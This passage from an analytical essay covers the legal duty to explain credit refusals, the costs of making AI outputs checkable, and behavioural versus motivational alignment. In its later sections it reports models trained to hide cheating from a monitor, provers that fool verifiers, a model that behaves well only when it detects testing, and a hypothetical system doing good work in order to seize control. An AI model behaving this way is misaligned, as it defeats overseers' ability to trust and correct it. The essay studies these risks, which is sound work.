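Ownership determines who has to deal with a mistake, but it doesn't require anyone to have understood the code beforehand. Sumner's team took responsibility for Bun's 19 regressions and fixed them without a person having read the whole program. A rule that someone must be able to explain every change before it is merged would be much stricter. An engineer who spent 30 hours a week reading at the same 300 lines an hour could approve 9,000 lines a week. At their fastest, Bun's agents wrote that many in about seven minutes.

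## Credit decisions that must come with reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give applicants specific reasons when they refuse a loan. Because this applies to every lender, one that pays for a scoring model it can explain does not have to compete with others that may refuse people without giving reasons.

Congress added the duty in 1976 mainly because lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and because applicants who know why a lender refused them can improve their finances or correct a mistake. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit.

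### What US lenders must disclose

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to be the principal factors that the lender actually considered or scored. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. A lender can't leave out a principal factor because it looks odd, so if the age of a car counted heavily against someone, the letter has to include it. The lender also can't just tick the closest item on a sample form. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

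The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees these rules, applied them to AI in a circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). The CFPB said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. This comes close to the acceptance rule, since a refusal the lender cannot explain is unlawful however good the forecast behind it. In a second circular in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders with complex models that the checklists in the sample forms would often not be enough, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

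The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. They were among 67 documents withdrawn together. The bureau had adopted a general policy of not issuing guidance, and a library summary of the notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), points out that it did not question the documents' content.

In the trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) writes that the bureau restated its position in a new circular on 5 May 2026. This is doubtful because, three months after the supposed date, the National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, made the same argument to members of Congress and relied on the two old circulars, which it described as rescinded.

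The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, not from any circular. The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, but none of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the reasons for a refusal. A lender that blames its algorithm today therefore has the same duty as in 2022, though the bureau's published interpretation of it is no longer in place.

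### From a score to a letter

Suppose a lender gives each applicant points on five factors and approves anyone with at least 600. All the numbers here are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who barely pass | Gap | Highest possible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 130 | 140 | 10 | 200 | 70 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 60 | 120 | 60 | 150 | 90 |
| Length of credit history | 70 | 90 | 20 | 200 | 130 |
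| Recent credit applications | 80 | 95 | 15 | 100 | 20 |
| Rent payments | 100 | 155 | 55 | 200 | 100 |
| **Total** | **440** | **600** | **160** | **850** | **410** |

The applicant scores 440 points and is refused. To pick the principal reasons, the lender has to choose what to compare her with. She lost the most points on card balances and rent payments if the comparison is with people who barely pass, but on length of credit history and rent payments if it is with a perfect score. Two lenders with identical models could therefore send her different letters that are both true.

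Suppose the letter lists card balances and late rent. If she improves both to the level of people who barely pass, she gains 115 points and reaches 555, so the lender will refuse her again. The reasons in the letter were accurate but didn't give her enough information to plan with, and the lender had no obligation to add the missing numbers.

She can check the data. If the rent record shows two late payments and her bank statements show one, she can dispute it. Her rights then depend on where the record came from, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If a consumer reporting agency supplied it, she can get a free copy of her file by asking within 60 days. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them, and let them correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended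 AI law means for banks* (2026).

But she can't check the score, because she doesn't know the points, the averages or the threshold. She has to trust that card balances mattered more than income.

### When the model is harder to read

A scorecard adds up points for each factor, so high card balances lower any applicant's score by the same number of points. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so even an accurate breakdown of a score by factor can mislead.

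Suppose a model estimates each applicant's chance of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 9%. An applicant with low balances and a long credit history would be at 6%. High balances or a short history alone would raise the estimate to 7%, but the two together would raise it to 14%, so the lender would refuse an applicant who has both.

SHAP, a common method for explaining such models, divides the result among the factors. It calculates how much the estimate changes when each factor is added, then averages that change over every possible order. High balances add 1 point if they come first and 7 points if they come after the short history, which averages to 4. The short history also gets 4, and 6 + 4 + 4 gives the right total of 14.

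Paying off her cards would bring her down to 7%, and the lender would approve her. But a reader of the breakdown would naturally conclude that paying them off would bring her down only to 10%, still above the limit. The breakdown is arithmetically correct but misleading as advice.

Other methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and take the reasons from the second. If the second model also refuses 95% of 10,000 applicants the first refused, the other 500 get reasons from a model that would have approved them. The CFPB said in a note to its 2022 circular that such methods only approximate the real model, so lenders must be able to confirm that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible.

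Accurate reasons can also hide what a factor stands for. In DeepMind's loan experiment, nationality determined the decisions, but the summaries almost never mentioned it. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in a similar way, PYMNTS reports. A letter that truthfully cites "late rent payments" may not reveal this. Applicants who suspect a proxy now have less recourse, because a 2026 amendment to Regulation B removed the "effects test", which dealt with rules that look neutral but fall more heavily on a protected group.

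The campaign group Better Markets says a federal bank regulator's AI framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

### An explanation that contradicted the decision

The same problem arose in European law after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet said it had weighted certain data about her equally and gave her a score, yet the score indicated very good credit. The explanation was easy to read, but the Vienna court saw clear signs that it was false.

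An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what CK would need to check the result: the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To confirm this information was accurate, she would also need a list of scores the company produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court thought a right to information would be useless if companies could give false answers that nobody could detect.

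The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. It held that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must give this explanation even if its system is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

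For the applicant with the 14% estimate, such an explanation might be, "With lower card balances, we would have approved you." This is better than the SHAP breakdown. It is true and useful, and anyone with access to the model can test it by running the model once with the lower balances. It is still incomplete, since a longer credit history would also have led to approval.

The applicant can't run the test herself, though. The Court did hold that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference between the score it disclosed and the one behind the refusal. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must show them to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. Someone outside the company therefore sees the evidence, but the judgment requires them to balance interests, not to test whether the explanation is accurate.

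### Newer European rights

The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case, the Court had read this to include a score from an outside agency if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026, covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision isn't based solely on it. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation, for a person to intervene, and for a review of the decision.

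Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring. The Act's duties for such systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them. The duties for this category now begin on 2 December 2027, and Article 86 will probably start to matter in practice then too. Loan applicants may never need Article 86, however. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that it applies only where no other EU law provides the right, and argues that the Consumer Credit Directive already does so for credit.

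Górski doubts that technical explanations help consumers at all. Developers designed methods such as SHAP for their own use, and he calls letters based on them a "regulatory fiction", meaning compliance on paper with no effect. He compares lenders to judges, who must justify their rulings by law and evidence but need not report which neurons fired during deliberation. In his view, lenders should likewise have to justify their refusals.

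This would give applicants more to challenge. A letter that cites the age of a car is truthful, but it doesn't show that car age is a fair ground for refusing credit. But a justification need not match what the model did. A lender could produce a respectable argument for a decision it made on other grounds, just as the translator writes a proof for an answer it has already received. The American rule guards against this by requiring lenders to state the factors actually scored. Applicants would be best served by getting both those factors and a defence of using them.

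### What somebody can check

A refusal involves several claims, and different people can check them.

| Claim | Who can check it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The data about the applicant are right | The applicant | A copy of the data |
| The stated reasons were the main ones | The lender, or a court or regulator with access | The model and the applicant's data |
| The model predicts defaults well | The lender or a regulator | Repayment records of many borrowers |
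| This applicant would have defaulted | Nobody | A loan that the lender never made |

The applicant can read the whole letter, but she can check only its first claim. According to German research mentioned in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an essay on the European rules, people also can't use the most popular explanation methods to tell whether the decision about them was wrong. This is expected, because these methods only describe how the model treats its inputs.

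The duty also has gaps and depends on enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center notes that landlords and banks that reject tenants or account holders because of a consumer report must disclose that they used one, but don't have to give reasons. The Federal Reserve listed violations of this simpler notice duty among the most common it found in 2022, and many courts have held that consumers can't sue over them.

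### Does a readable model predict worse?

If lenders have to give up accuracy to explain their decisions, applicants suffer too, through more wrong refusals or higher interest. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that lenders usually don't have to make this trade. For tables of meaningful facts, such as income and payment history, many models tend to predict about equally well, and some are likely to be simple enough to read. She therefore opposes explaining opaque models after the fact. An explanation that sometimes disagrees with the model is wrong in those cases, and if it never disagreed, lenders could use it instead of the model.

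Rudin and colleagues entered a 2018 competition that used real credit data and was run by FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score. They built a transparent model from small groups of related factors and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks. This is one dataset, and the team had an incentive to tune its own entry well, but the result shows that a transparent model can match neural networks on the kind of data lenders have long used.

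A comparison from criminal justice suggests the same conclusion. COMPAS is a proprietary program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one Florida county in which COMPAS was no more accurate than a two-factor model or the pooled guesses of people without expertise. Its secrecy had not given defendants more accurate predictions. However, reoffending is hard for anyone to predict, so the result may have little bearing on lending, where the data are richer.

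According to Górski, research shows that banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough. This fits Rudin's view but can't confirm it. Banks may choose simpler models because they lose little accuracy by doing so, or because the law makes complex models risky.

Small differences in default rates can matter at a lender's scale. Suppose a readable model approves as many people as an opaque one, but 5.2% of its borrowers default instead of 5.0%. On 10,000 loans, that is 20 more defaults. If each costs $5,000, the legibility tax is $100,000, or $10 per loan. Most applicants would probably accept that in exchange for accurate reasons. The gap in default rates could be wider where lenders use raw text or long records of bank transactions, to which Rudin's argument applies less well.

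### Testing instead of explaining

Konrad and colleagues argue that regulators shouldn't make understanding a model's internal workings the decisive condition for using it. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Understanding a model doesn't guarantee control over it either. In one clinical study they cite, there was a gap of 53 percentage points between how often a model's internal state registered a hazard and how often its output reflected it.

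They also argue that permission should cover a specific use, because AI performance varies so much between similar tasks. In a field experiment, management consultants with AI did better on many tasks, but on one task beyond the AI's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than consultants without it.

Their alternative has six requirements: a defined area of use, outputs that somebody can check, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a way to appeal, and conditions for withdrawing the system. Strength on one can't make up for the absence of another, so a system's overall score is its lowest score on any requirement. A system that meets five of the six scores 0 and doesn't get permission, even though its average would be 83%.

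They rate US credit law high on defined use, responsibility and appeal, medium on checking and withdrawal, and low on monitoring. Monitoring is a real weakness of relying on reasons. A lender could send ten thousand letters with accurate reasons while its model gradually gets worse at telling good borrowers from bad, and no single recipient could notice. Only someone who compares forecasts with repayments across many loans would see the decline.

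The proposal is very demanding, though. Konrad and colleagues rate five fields, including medicine and hiring, and give each at least one low rating. If "low" counts as absent, the minimum rule would block AI in all five unless each company supplied whatever the law does not provide.

It also leaves more room for explanation than its title suggests. Its test for appeals is whether people can "obtain reasons and appeal", so a lender with an excellent forecasting record but no reasons to give would fail. The paper rejects the demand to understand how a model works internally, which Regulation B never required. Regulation B requires the factors behind a decision, and a lender can sometimes establish those by testing how the model responds to changed data.

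In DeepMind's loan experiment, the model that relied on nationality scored higher, so anyone choosing by performance alone would have picked it. Real lending records can contain similar patterns if past lenders discriminated.

Performance is also harder to measure in lending than in surgery, because lenders see repayment only from the people they approve. If a model wrongly refuses every applicant under 25, its repayment figures may look excellent, and the lender will have no data on young borrowers that could show the mistake. A letter giving age as the reason would expose the problem at once, and under the Act it would also be evidence of unlawful discrimination.

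## What the requirement costs and whether competitors would pay

US law requires every lender to give reasons for denying credit, but an AI company that accepts only checkable outputs usually has competitors that are free to sell the kinds of output it rejects. Its rule will therefore last only if the company can withstand that disadvantage or its competitors have to follow the same rule.

| Case | Who checks | What is lost | Who bears the loss | Did better methods shrink it? |
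|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic written for a weaker model | A smaller model | Accuracy, about 60% instead of 80% | Users | Yes, with a separate translator |
| Translated arithmetic | A smaller model | One right answer in 1,024, extra computation, and any right answers the verifier rejects | Users and the developer | The translator is itself the better method |
| Plans approved in advance | An overseer | Good plans the overseer doesn't recognise (number unknown) | Whoever the plans would have helped | Untested, though better-informed overseers should help |
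| Readable reasoning | A person or a monitoring model | Computation, sometimes a little accuracy | The developer, or customers through prices | Partly |
| Riemann proof | Proof checkers, and mathematicians who vetted the statement | The work of writing it in Lean or, if a person must be able to read it, the whole theorem for now | Mathematicians | Partly: a rewrite cut 17 million lines to 112,827 |
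| Bun's new code | Engineers | About 65 weeks of reading | The developer, and users who wait | Partly: the unsafe blocks alone take two weeks |
| Credit decisions | The lender checks the reasons, the applicant her data | Possibly some accuracy in predicting defaults | Lenders, and borrowers through interest rates | Yes, in one competition |

These losses can't be added up or ranked. The 65 weeks depend on an assumed reading speed, and nobody has measured the loss from approving plans in advance well. To compare 20 points of accuracy on school arithmetic with 65 weeks of an engineer's time, someone would first have to decide how much a right answer and a week are worth. Even the two accuracy figures for ordinary prover-verifier training, a loss of about 20 points at OpenAI and 35 in Kim and Lee's version, come from different setups.

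The losses also arise at different points. Training for checkability lowers a model's accuracy before anybody checks anything, while the engineers spent their weeks on the checking itself. Some losses also recur. Kirchner and colleagues imagine a very capable system that writes efficient code that is hard to read. Reading a program takes time once, but if the readable version runs 5% slower, its owner loses that time on every run.

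The table also leaves out the rule's benefits. A reader would probably have caught at least one of the mistakes that got past Bun's tests. In DeepMind's coding experiment, the model trained with MONA wrote better programs than the unrestricted one, so the restriction was a net gain in that case.

### Leike's three taxes

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, suggested a way to measure some of these losses in one unit. His three categories concern alignment in general, but they fit legibility well. The accuracy lost in the arithmetic experiment is a performance tax, and the extra training of the translator is a development tax. If Bun's team had read all the code before merging it, the delay would have been a time-to-deployment tax.

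Leike's examples come from InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. He guessed that it cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that work would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The process took about nine months for GPT-3, but later took about three because the team could reuse data and code. Leike warned against extrapolating this improvement, since more capable models will eventually need different methods.

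Leike expresses a performance tax in computation as the percentage of extra computation an aligned model needs when answering to match the unaligned model's score. A model that always writes two answers and keeps the better one has a tax of 100%. If it writes four answers on 10% of tasks and one on the rest, its average computation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original, so the tax is 30%. Leike's post gives 40% because, as a reader pointed out, it counts all four answers as extra, although the model would have written one of them anyway.

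The gap between 60% and 80% in the arithmetic experiment doesn't convert to a single value in this unit. Suppose the prover has a 60% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and the verifier always recognises a right solution. Two attempts then include a right one with probability 1 − 0.4² = 84%, so a 100% tax is more than enough to close the gap. But if the prover always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the rest, more attempts won't help.

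Real models fall somewhere in between. OpenAI's provers were consistently right or consistently wrong on about a third of the problems. Kirchner and colleagues tested how well verifiers pick the best of up to 2,560 solutions per problem, and verifiers from later rounds chose better. But the researchers gave the verifiers equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the test doesn't show how much computation would restore the lost accuracy.

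How much capability a model loses when its reasoning is made readable seems to depend heavily on the model and its training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) compares how capable small models are with how well their reasoning can be monitored. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the two rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions elsewhere. For Qwen3-4B, they moved in opposite directions in mathematics and together in coding. A version of the DeepSeek model trained to follow instructions became highly monitorable but performed substantially worse.

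In a coding test, Anwar and colleagues trained a small model against a monitor until the model hid its cheating so well that the monitor caught only 1.4% of cases. After their repair training, the monitor caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The repaired model also solved more problems honestly than the other versions they compared. Rewarding the model only for longer reasoning, to about the same length, raised the share caught to 3.9%, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement. Even after the repair training, the monitor still missed most of the cheating.

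### The Go master who has to explain

These results don't show whether the tax must become large at high levels of skill. *Limits to Legibility*, an essay about human reasoning, gives a reason to expect that it must. According to the essay, mastery of a field often consists of trained intuition that the master can't put into words. In its example, a Go master who played only the moves they could best justify would become "a much weaker player".

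AlphaGo similarly combines a tree search, which follows sequences of moves that anyone can replay on a board, with a neural network, which estimates how promising a position is. The network learned to make these estimates from a huge number of games, and nobody can trace an estimate back to particular ones. According to the essay, AlphaGo would probably play worse if much more of its computation went to the search and less to the network.

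The essay also warns that demanding reasons produces bad ones. People often reach a conclusion by intuition and argue for it afterwards. If somebody refutes the argument, the person who made it may give up a correct conclusion. A Go program could likewise defend a move by showing a few continuations in which it works. If the opponent has ten sensible replies at each turn, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 continuations after five turns, even when the program has only one answer to each reply. Three hand-picked continuations out of that many are almost no evidence that the move is good.

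The history of chess programs partly supports the argument. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023) notes that the best programs replaced hand-crafted rules for judging positions with neural networks. They became much stronger but harder to interpret. Yet IBM's Deep Blue, which used hand-crafted rules, had already defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Requiring an interpretable program would therefore mean a large loss of playing strength for someone who needs the strongest program available, but perhaps none for someone choosing between a program and a human expert.

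The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of legibility. A person can read each hand-crafted rule, but the program applies the rules to millions of positions before it moves, too many for anyone to read through.

People can also learn some of what the networks have learned. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, describes a DeepMind study that extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, using positions that illustrated each one. All four got better at solving such positions. This suggests that training the evaluator can reduce the loss, although few fields have evaluators as skilled as these.

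The essay seems to have drawn no detailed published rebuttal, but Filan and Lindner's discussion of Move 37 works as a partial one. The Go master in the essay has to produce a justification, while an overseer only has to recognise that a move is good, perhaps after a long debate among experts. A solver with a separate translator can also still use intuition, because the translator writes the justification afterwards. The rule still excludes good moves that nobody can make a sound case for.

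For those moves, the essay recommends describing the experience behind an intuition and how often similar intuitions have been right. That is good advice in Go, where the final score shows who won, but it offers much weaker protection when a system can influence the record, as with the firewall that silences its own alarms. The essay doesn't reject legibility altogether, and its author thinks society would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning.

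### Could a checkable plan secure the world?

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be lethal. It concerns what he calls a pivotal act, a large action that would stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His argument runs as follows:

1. People can't carry out such an act today, so they would need an AI that knows things they don't. At a minimum, it would know that a certain series of actions has the desired result.
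2. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do.
3. If they could fully understand the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI would have to be much weaker than people in that field.

Yudkowsky concludes that no output that people can check is powerful enough to save the world. He compares the problem to showing someone in the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner. They still wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physical laws they don't know.

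Paul Christiano disputes both parts of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. His experience is that in virtually every field of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He also rejects the idea that safety depends on one decisive act. He thinks AI systems could instead reduce the danger through many smaller contributions that people could check one at a time, such as alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the risk.

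*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports what eight members of the team thought of the list. They counted this claim among the most controversial within the team. Both comments they published on it disagree, one because verification is easier than generation and the other because of the focus on a pivotal act. But several members agreed with a related point, that people can't judge an AI's output by predicting its consequences in the world. One of them thought people might be able to evaluate the reasoning instead.

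The whole disagreement may depend on how easy verification is. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* treats this as the main difference between its author's views and Christiano's. If the author changed his mind about it, most of his other views would come to resemble Christiano's.

The Riemann proof is a counterexample to the general idea behind step 3. It went beyond what any mathematician had achieved, yet a program can check it in minutes. However, mathematicians had agreed on the statement beforehand, and a theorem has no side effects, unlike a new drug or a plan for the electricity grid. Yudkowsky is right that people can't foresee every consequence of such a drug or plan, but they can't do that for human plans either, and the acceptance rule doesn't require it.

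Christiano's experience of research is also limited evidence, because engineers seldom search through millions of designs for one that will fool a reviewer. OpenAI's sneaky provers did something close to this, and their errors became harder to see. Even if checking is easy when the author is trying to be right, it may be much harder when the author has been trained to win approval.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives little reason to expect a heavy burden on ordinary work such as software or tax advice. The rule would probably reject nearly everything useful if the task were a single plan with vast and irreversible effects. Whether the world needs such a plan is a separate question, and the DeepMind team said its members' disagreements depend partly on how powerful a system or plan must be to save the world.

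### Two companies and one market

A cost that a company could easily afford if it had no competitors may still be too high if customers can go elsewhere. As an illustration, suppose companies A and B equally share a market worth $100 million a year. Following the acceptance rule costs a company $5 million in computation and checking. Each company that doesn't follow the rule makes mistakes that cost both companies $4 million each, because customers lose trust in the whole industry.

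In one version of the market, customers prefer speed. If only one company follows the rule, customers worth $10 million leave it for the other. In another version, enough customers value checked outputs that $3 million moves towards the company with the rule. A's profits, in millions of dollars, are then:

| A | B | Customers prefer speed | Customers value checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Rule | 45 | 45 |
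| Rule | No rule | 31 | 44 |
| No rule | Rule | 56 | 43 |
| No rule | No rule | 42 | 42 |

When customers prefer speed, A and B each earn $11 million more without the rule, whatever the other does. Both therefore abandon it and earn $42 million each, although they would each earn $45 million if both kept it.

When customers value checking, A earns $2 million more with the rule, even if B has none, because the customers it gains are worth $3 million, the mistakes it avoids are worth $4 million, and the rule costs $5 million. In general, a company can afford to follow the rule alone if these two benefits add up to more than the cost. Better methods can also make the rule worth following alone. If following it cost $3 million and customers no longer noticed any difference in speed, each company would earn $1 million more by doing so.

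If the mistakes harm only outsiders, each company earns $50 million when neither follows the rule and $45 million when both do, so the companies have no reason to want even a joint agreement to follow it.

Leike thought real AI markets were close to the version in which customers prefer speed. Customers who use a model through a programming interface can switch easily, so he suggested that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The two competitors became more widely used, but he noted that the products differed in other ways too.

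### What could keep the rule in place

**Customers.** Alignment can make a product more attractive. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size that had only been pretrained. On prompts from OpenAI's testing site, people even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Leike calls this a negative tax, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* discusses whether safety methods more generally could have this effect.

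Checkable outputs could have similar appeal in software, where maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests. A coding agent whose changes are easy to review saves its customers work. But customers pay for checks only if they can see them and would suffer from the mistakes. When a bank buys a scoring model that wrongly refuses an applicant, much of the harm falls on the applicant.

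In the example, a company gains $11 million by dropping the rule when customers prefer speed. Liability would lead it to keep the rule if courts made it pay more than that for the resulting harm. This depends on victims noticing the harm and tracing it to the output. If only a quarter of the harm led to successful claims, compensation for all of it would have to exceed $44 million to have the same effect. Tracing is hardest for subtle errors in outputs that nobody has read, which are the errors the rule is supposed to prevent.

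If both companies adopt the same standard, each gets $45 million instead of $42 million. But each could still gain $11 million by secretly breaking the standard, so someone has to be able to detect violations. Existing commitments are too weak for this. Developers' statements about readable reasoning set no minimum, and the disclosures that Davies and Bearman propose are voluntary. A standard based on a legibility score would also give companies an incentive to train models for the score.

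A law can impose the same cost on every company that sells in a market, as credit law does for lenders. The newer AI laws mostly have aims other than making outputs checkable. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A US Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). A company could fully meet such duties and still sell outputs that nobody can check.

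Two bills introduced in California on 7 December 2026 would go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports both and considers SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, the more aggressive. SB 27 would set minimum spending on safety and security, limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, and delay the use of new models in that research. It could also limit how fast capabilities advance.

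Requiring a minimum level of safety spending would help legibility only indirectly. If both companies in the example had to spend $5 million on safety anyway, dropping the rule would not save them that money. But when customers prefer speed, dropping it would still bring in $10 million of business and cost $4 million in mistakes, so each company would earn $6 million more without the rule. A duty to produce checkable outputs would remove that advantage. Among the seven cases, only credit law comes close to imposing such a duty.

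Leike is most hopeful about AI systems that do alignment research inside laboratories. These systems don't have to win customers, and he thinks laboratories should share what they learn, so a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable. Suppose the research needed for each new model would cost 1% of that model's development budget before any tax. A tax of 1,000% would raise this to 11%, which a large company could afford. If the research cost a hundred times as much, it would equal the whole development budget, so a company could afford that only if the untaxed research cost much less than 1% of the budget.

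Leike adds that the costs compound if each generation of models has a higher tax than the last. The outlook is better if researchers need to find a lasting solution only once, because the total then only has to be an amount humanity can raise in time.

Delay is a greater problem than computation here. Leike writes that if alignment research fell behind the rest of AI development, people would have to slow or pause that development, which would be very hard to coordinate. A laboratory can buy more computers to make up for a tenfold performance tax, but it can't as easily hire researchers who can judge the results. The competitive pressure also returns as soon as the same systems are used to make models more capable, because a laboratory that waits for people to check each result may fall behind one that doesn't.

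## Whether legibility describes what a system does or why it does it

A laboratory that checks every result from an AI system still has to decide how much freedom to give that system. A thousand good results could come from a system that is trying to help or from one that is waiting for people to stop checking. Whether that difference matters depends on which criterion of alignment one uses.

### Two ways to judge a system

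A behavioral criterion covers only what a system does or outputs. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, describe the behavioral problem as how to create an agent that "behaves in accordance with what a human wants". Mowshowitz quotes a similar definition from OpenAI: making AI systems "behave as intended and responsive to human oversight". *Definition of alignment science I like* (2025) defends the behavioral view for the whole field, on the grounds that it keeps attention on what systems do.

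A motivational criterion concerns what a system is trying to do. Paul Christiano defends one in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He counts an assistant as aligned if it buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, even if the operator prefers oranges. Knowing more about the operator would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

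The main argument for looking at motives is that they help predict what a system will do in new situations. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* compares three kinds of system that could behave identically in training. One wants reward, one wants long-term power and goes along with training to get it, and one has a set of habits that happen to score well. All three would cheat on a coding test if cheating raised their scores. After release, the system that wants power might try to disable its oversight, while the one with habits might not try anything that ambitious.

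The main argument for looking at behaviour is that people can observe it. Christiano concedes that his definition is "extremely imprecise", since it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. A system's motive can't simply be whatever its training rewarded. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproduction, but few people try to have as many children as possible. Kenton and colleagues add that asking the system wouldn't establish its motive, because nobody would know whether to trust the answer.

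Judging behaviour is also different from judging outcomes. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines an AI system that in 2000 invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. If Transformers later caused great harm, judging the system by outcomes would mean calling it misaligned decades after the invention. Großmann prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time.

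### The same report from opposite motives

Suppose systems A and B each compare a company's 400 payments with its bank statements and produce the same two-page report. A aims to help the accountant, while B aims to gain control of the company's payments and expects to get it after a year of good work. The accountant can check every line, and both reports pass.

In the acceptance rule, the verdict is e(x, z), where x is the task and z is the output. The expression doesn't include the system that produced z, so the same evaluator must give identical outputs for the same task the same verdict. Legibility is therefore behavioral, a relation between an output and an evaluator that doesn't depend on the motive behind the output.

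More reports may not help. Say the accountant starts with a 1% suspicion that the system is B, and A never makes a mistake. If B made a mistake in one report in ten, 50 flawless reports would reduce the suspicion to about 0.005%. If B always writes exactly what A would write, the suspicion should stay at 1% after 50 reports or 5,000.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if a system can respond to signs that it is being tested, good behaviour in a finite set of tests shows only that it belongs to the class of systems that behave well in those tests. As an example, he trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation. It behaved differently on prompts with the same meaning that lacked those signs. Because he built the model to behave this way, it shows that such systems can exist but not how common they are.

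An alignment hypothesis, in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, specifies how a system behaves in every possible situation, so the theorem is equally a problem for anyone who wants good behaviour outside the tests and doesn't care about motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) defines a motivation as a model of a system's inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions, without any claim about mechanisms inside it. On that definition, A and B have different motives because they would act differently once they controlled the payments, and much of the dispute between the two criteria is about untested behaviour.

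*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) calls the broader property dispositional alignment. It requires a system to keep responding appropriately when contexts and incentives change. Developers could investigate this by changing the incentives, for example by credibly offering a system a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that wants reward would accept, while one that wants lasting influence would refuse, to avoid exposing itself. But a system trying to do what its developers wanted might also refuse, so the test can't distinguish the best case from the worst. *From personas to intentions* therefore argues for combining such interventions with evidence from inside the model.

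### Outputs nobody submitted and evaluators who change

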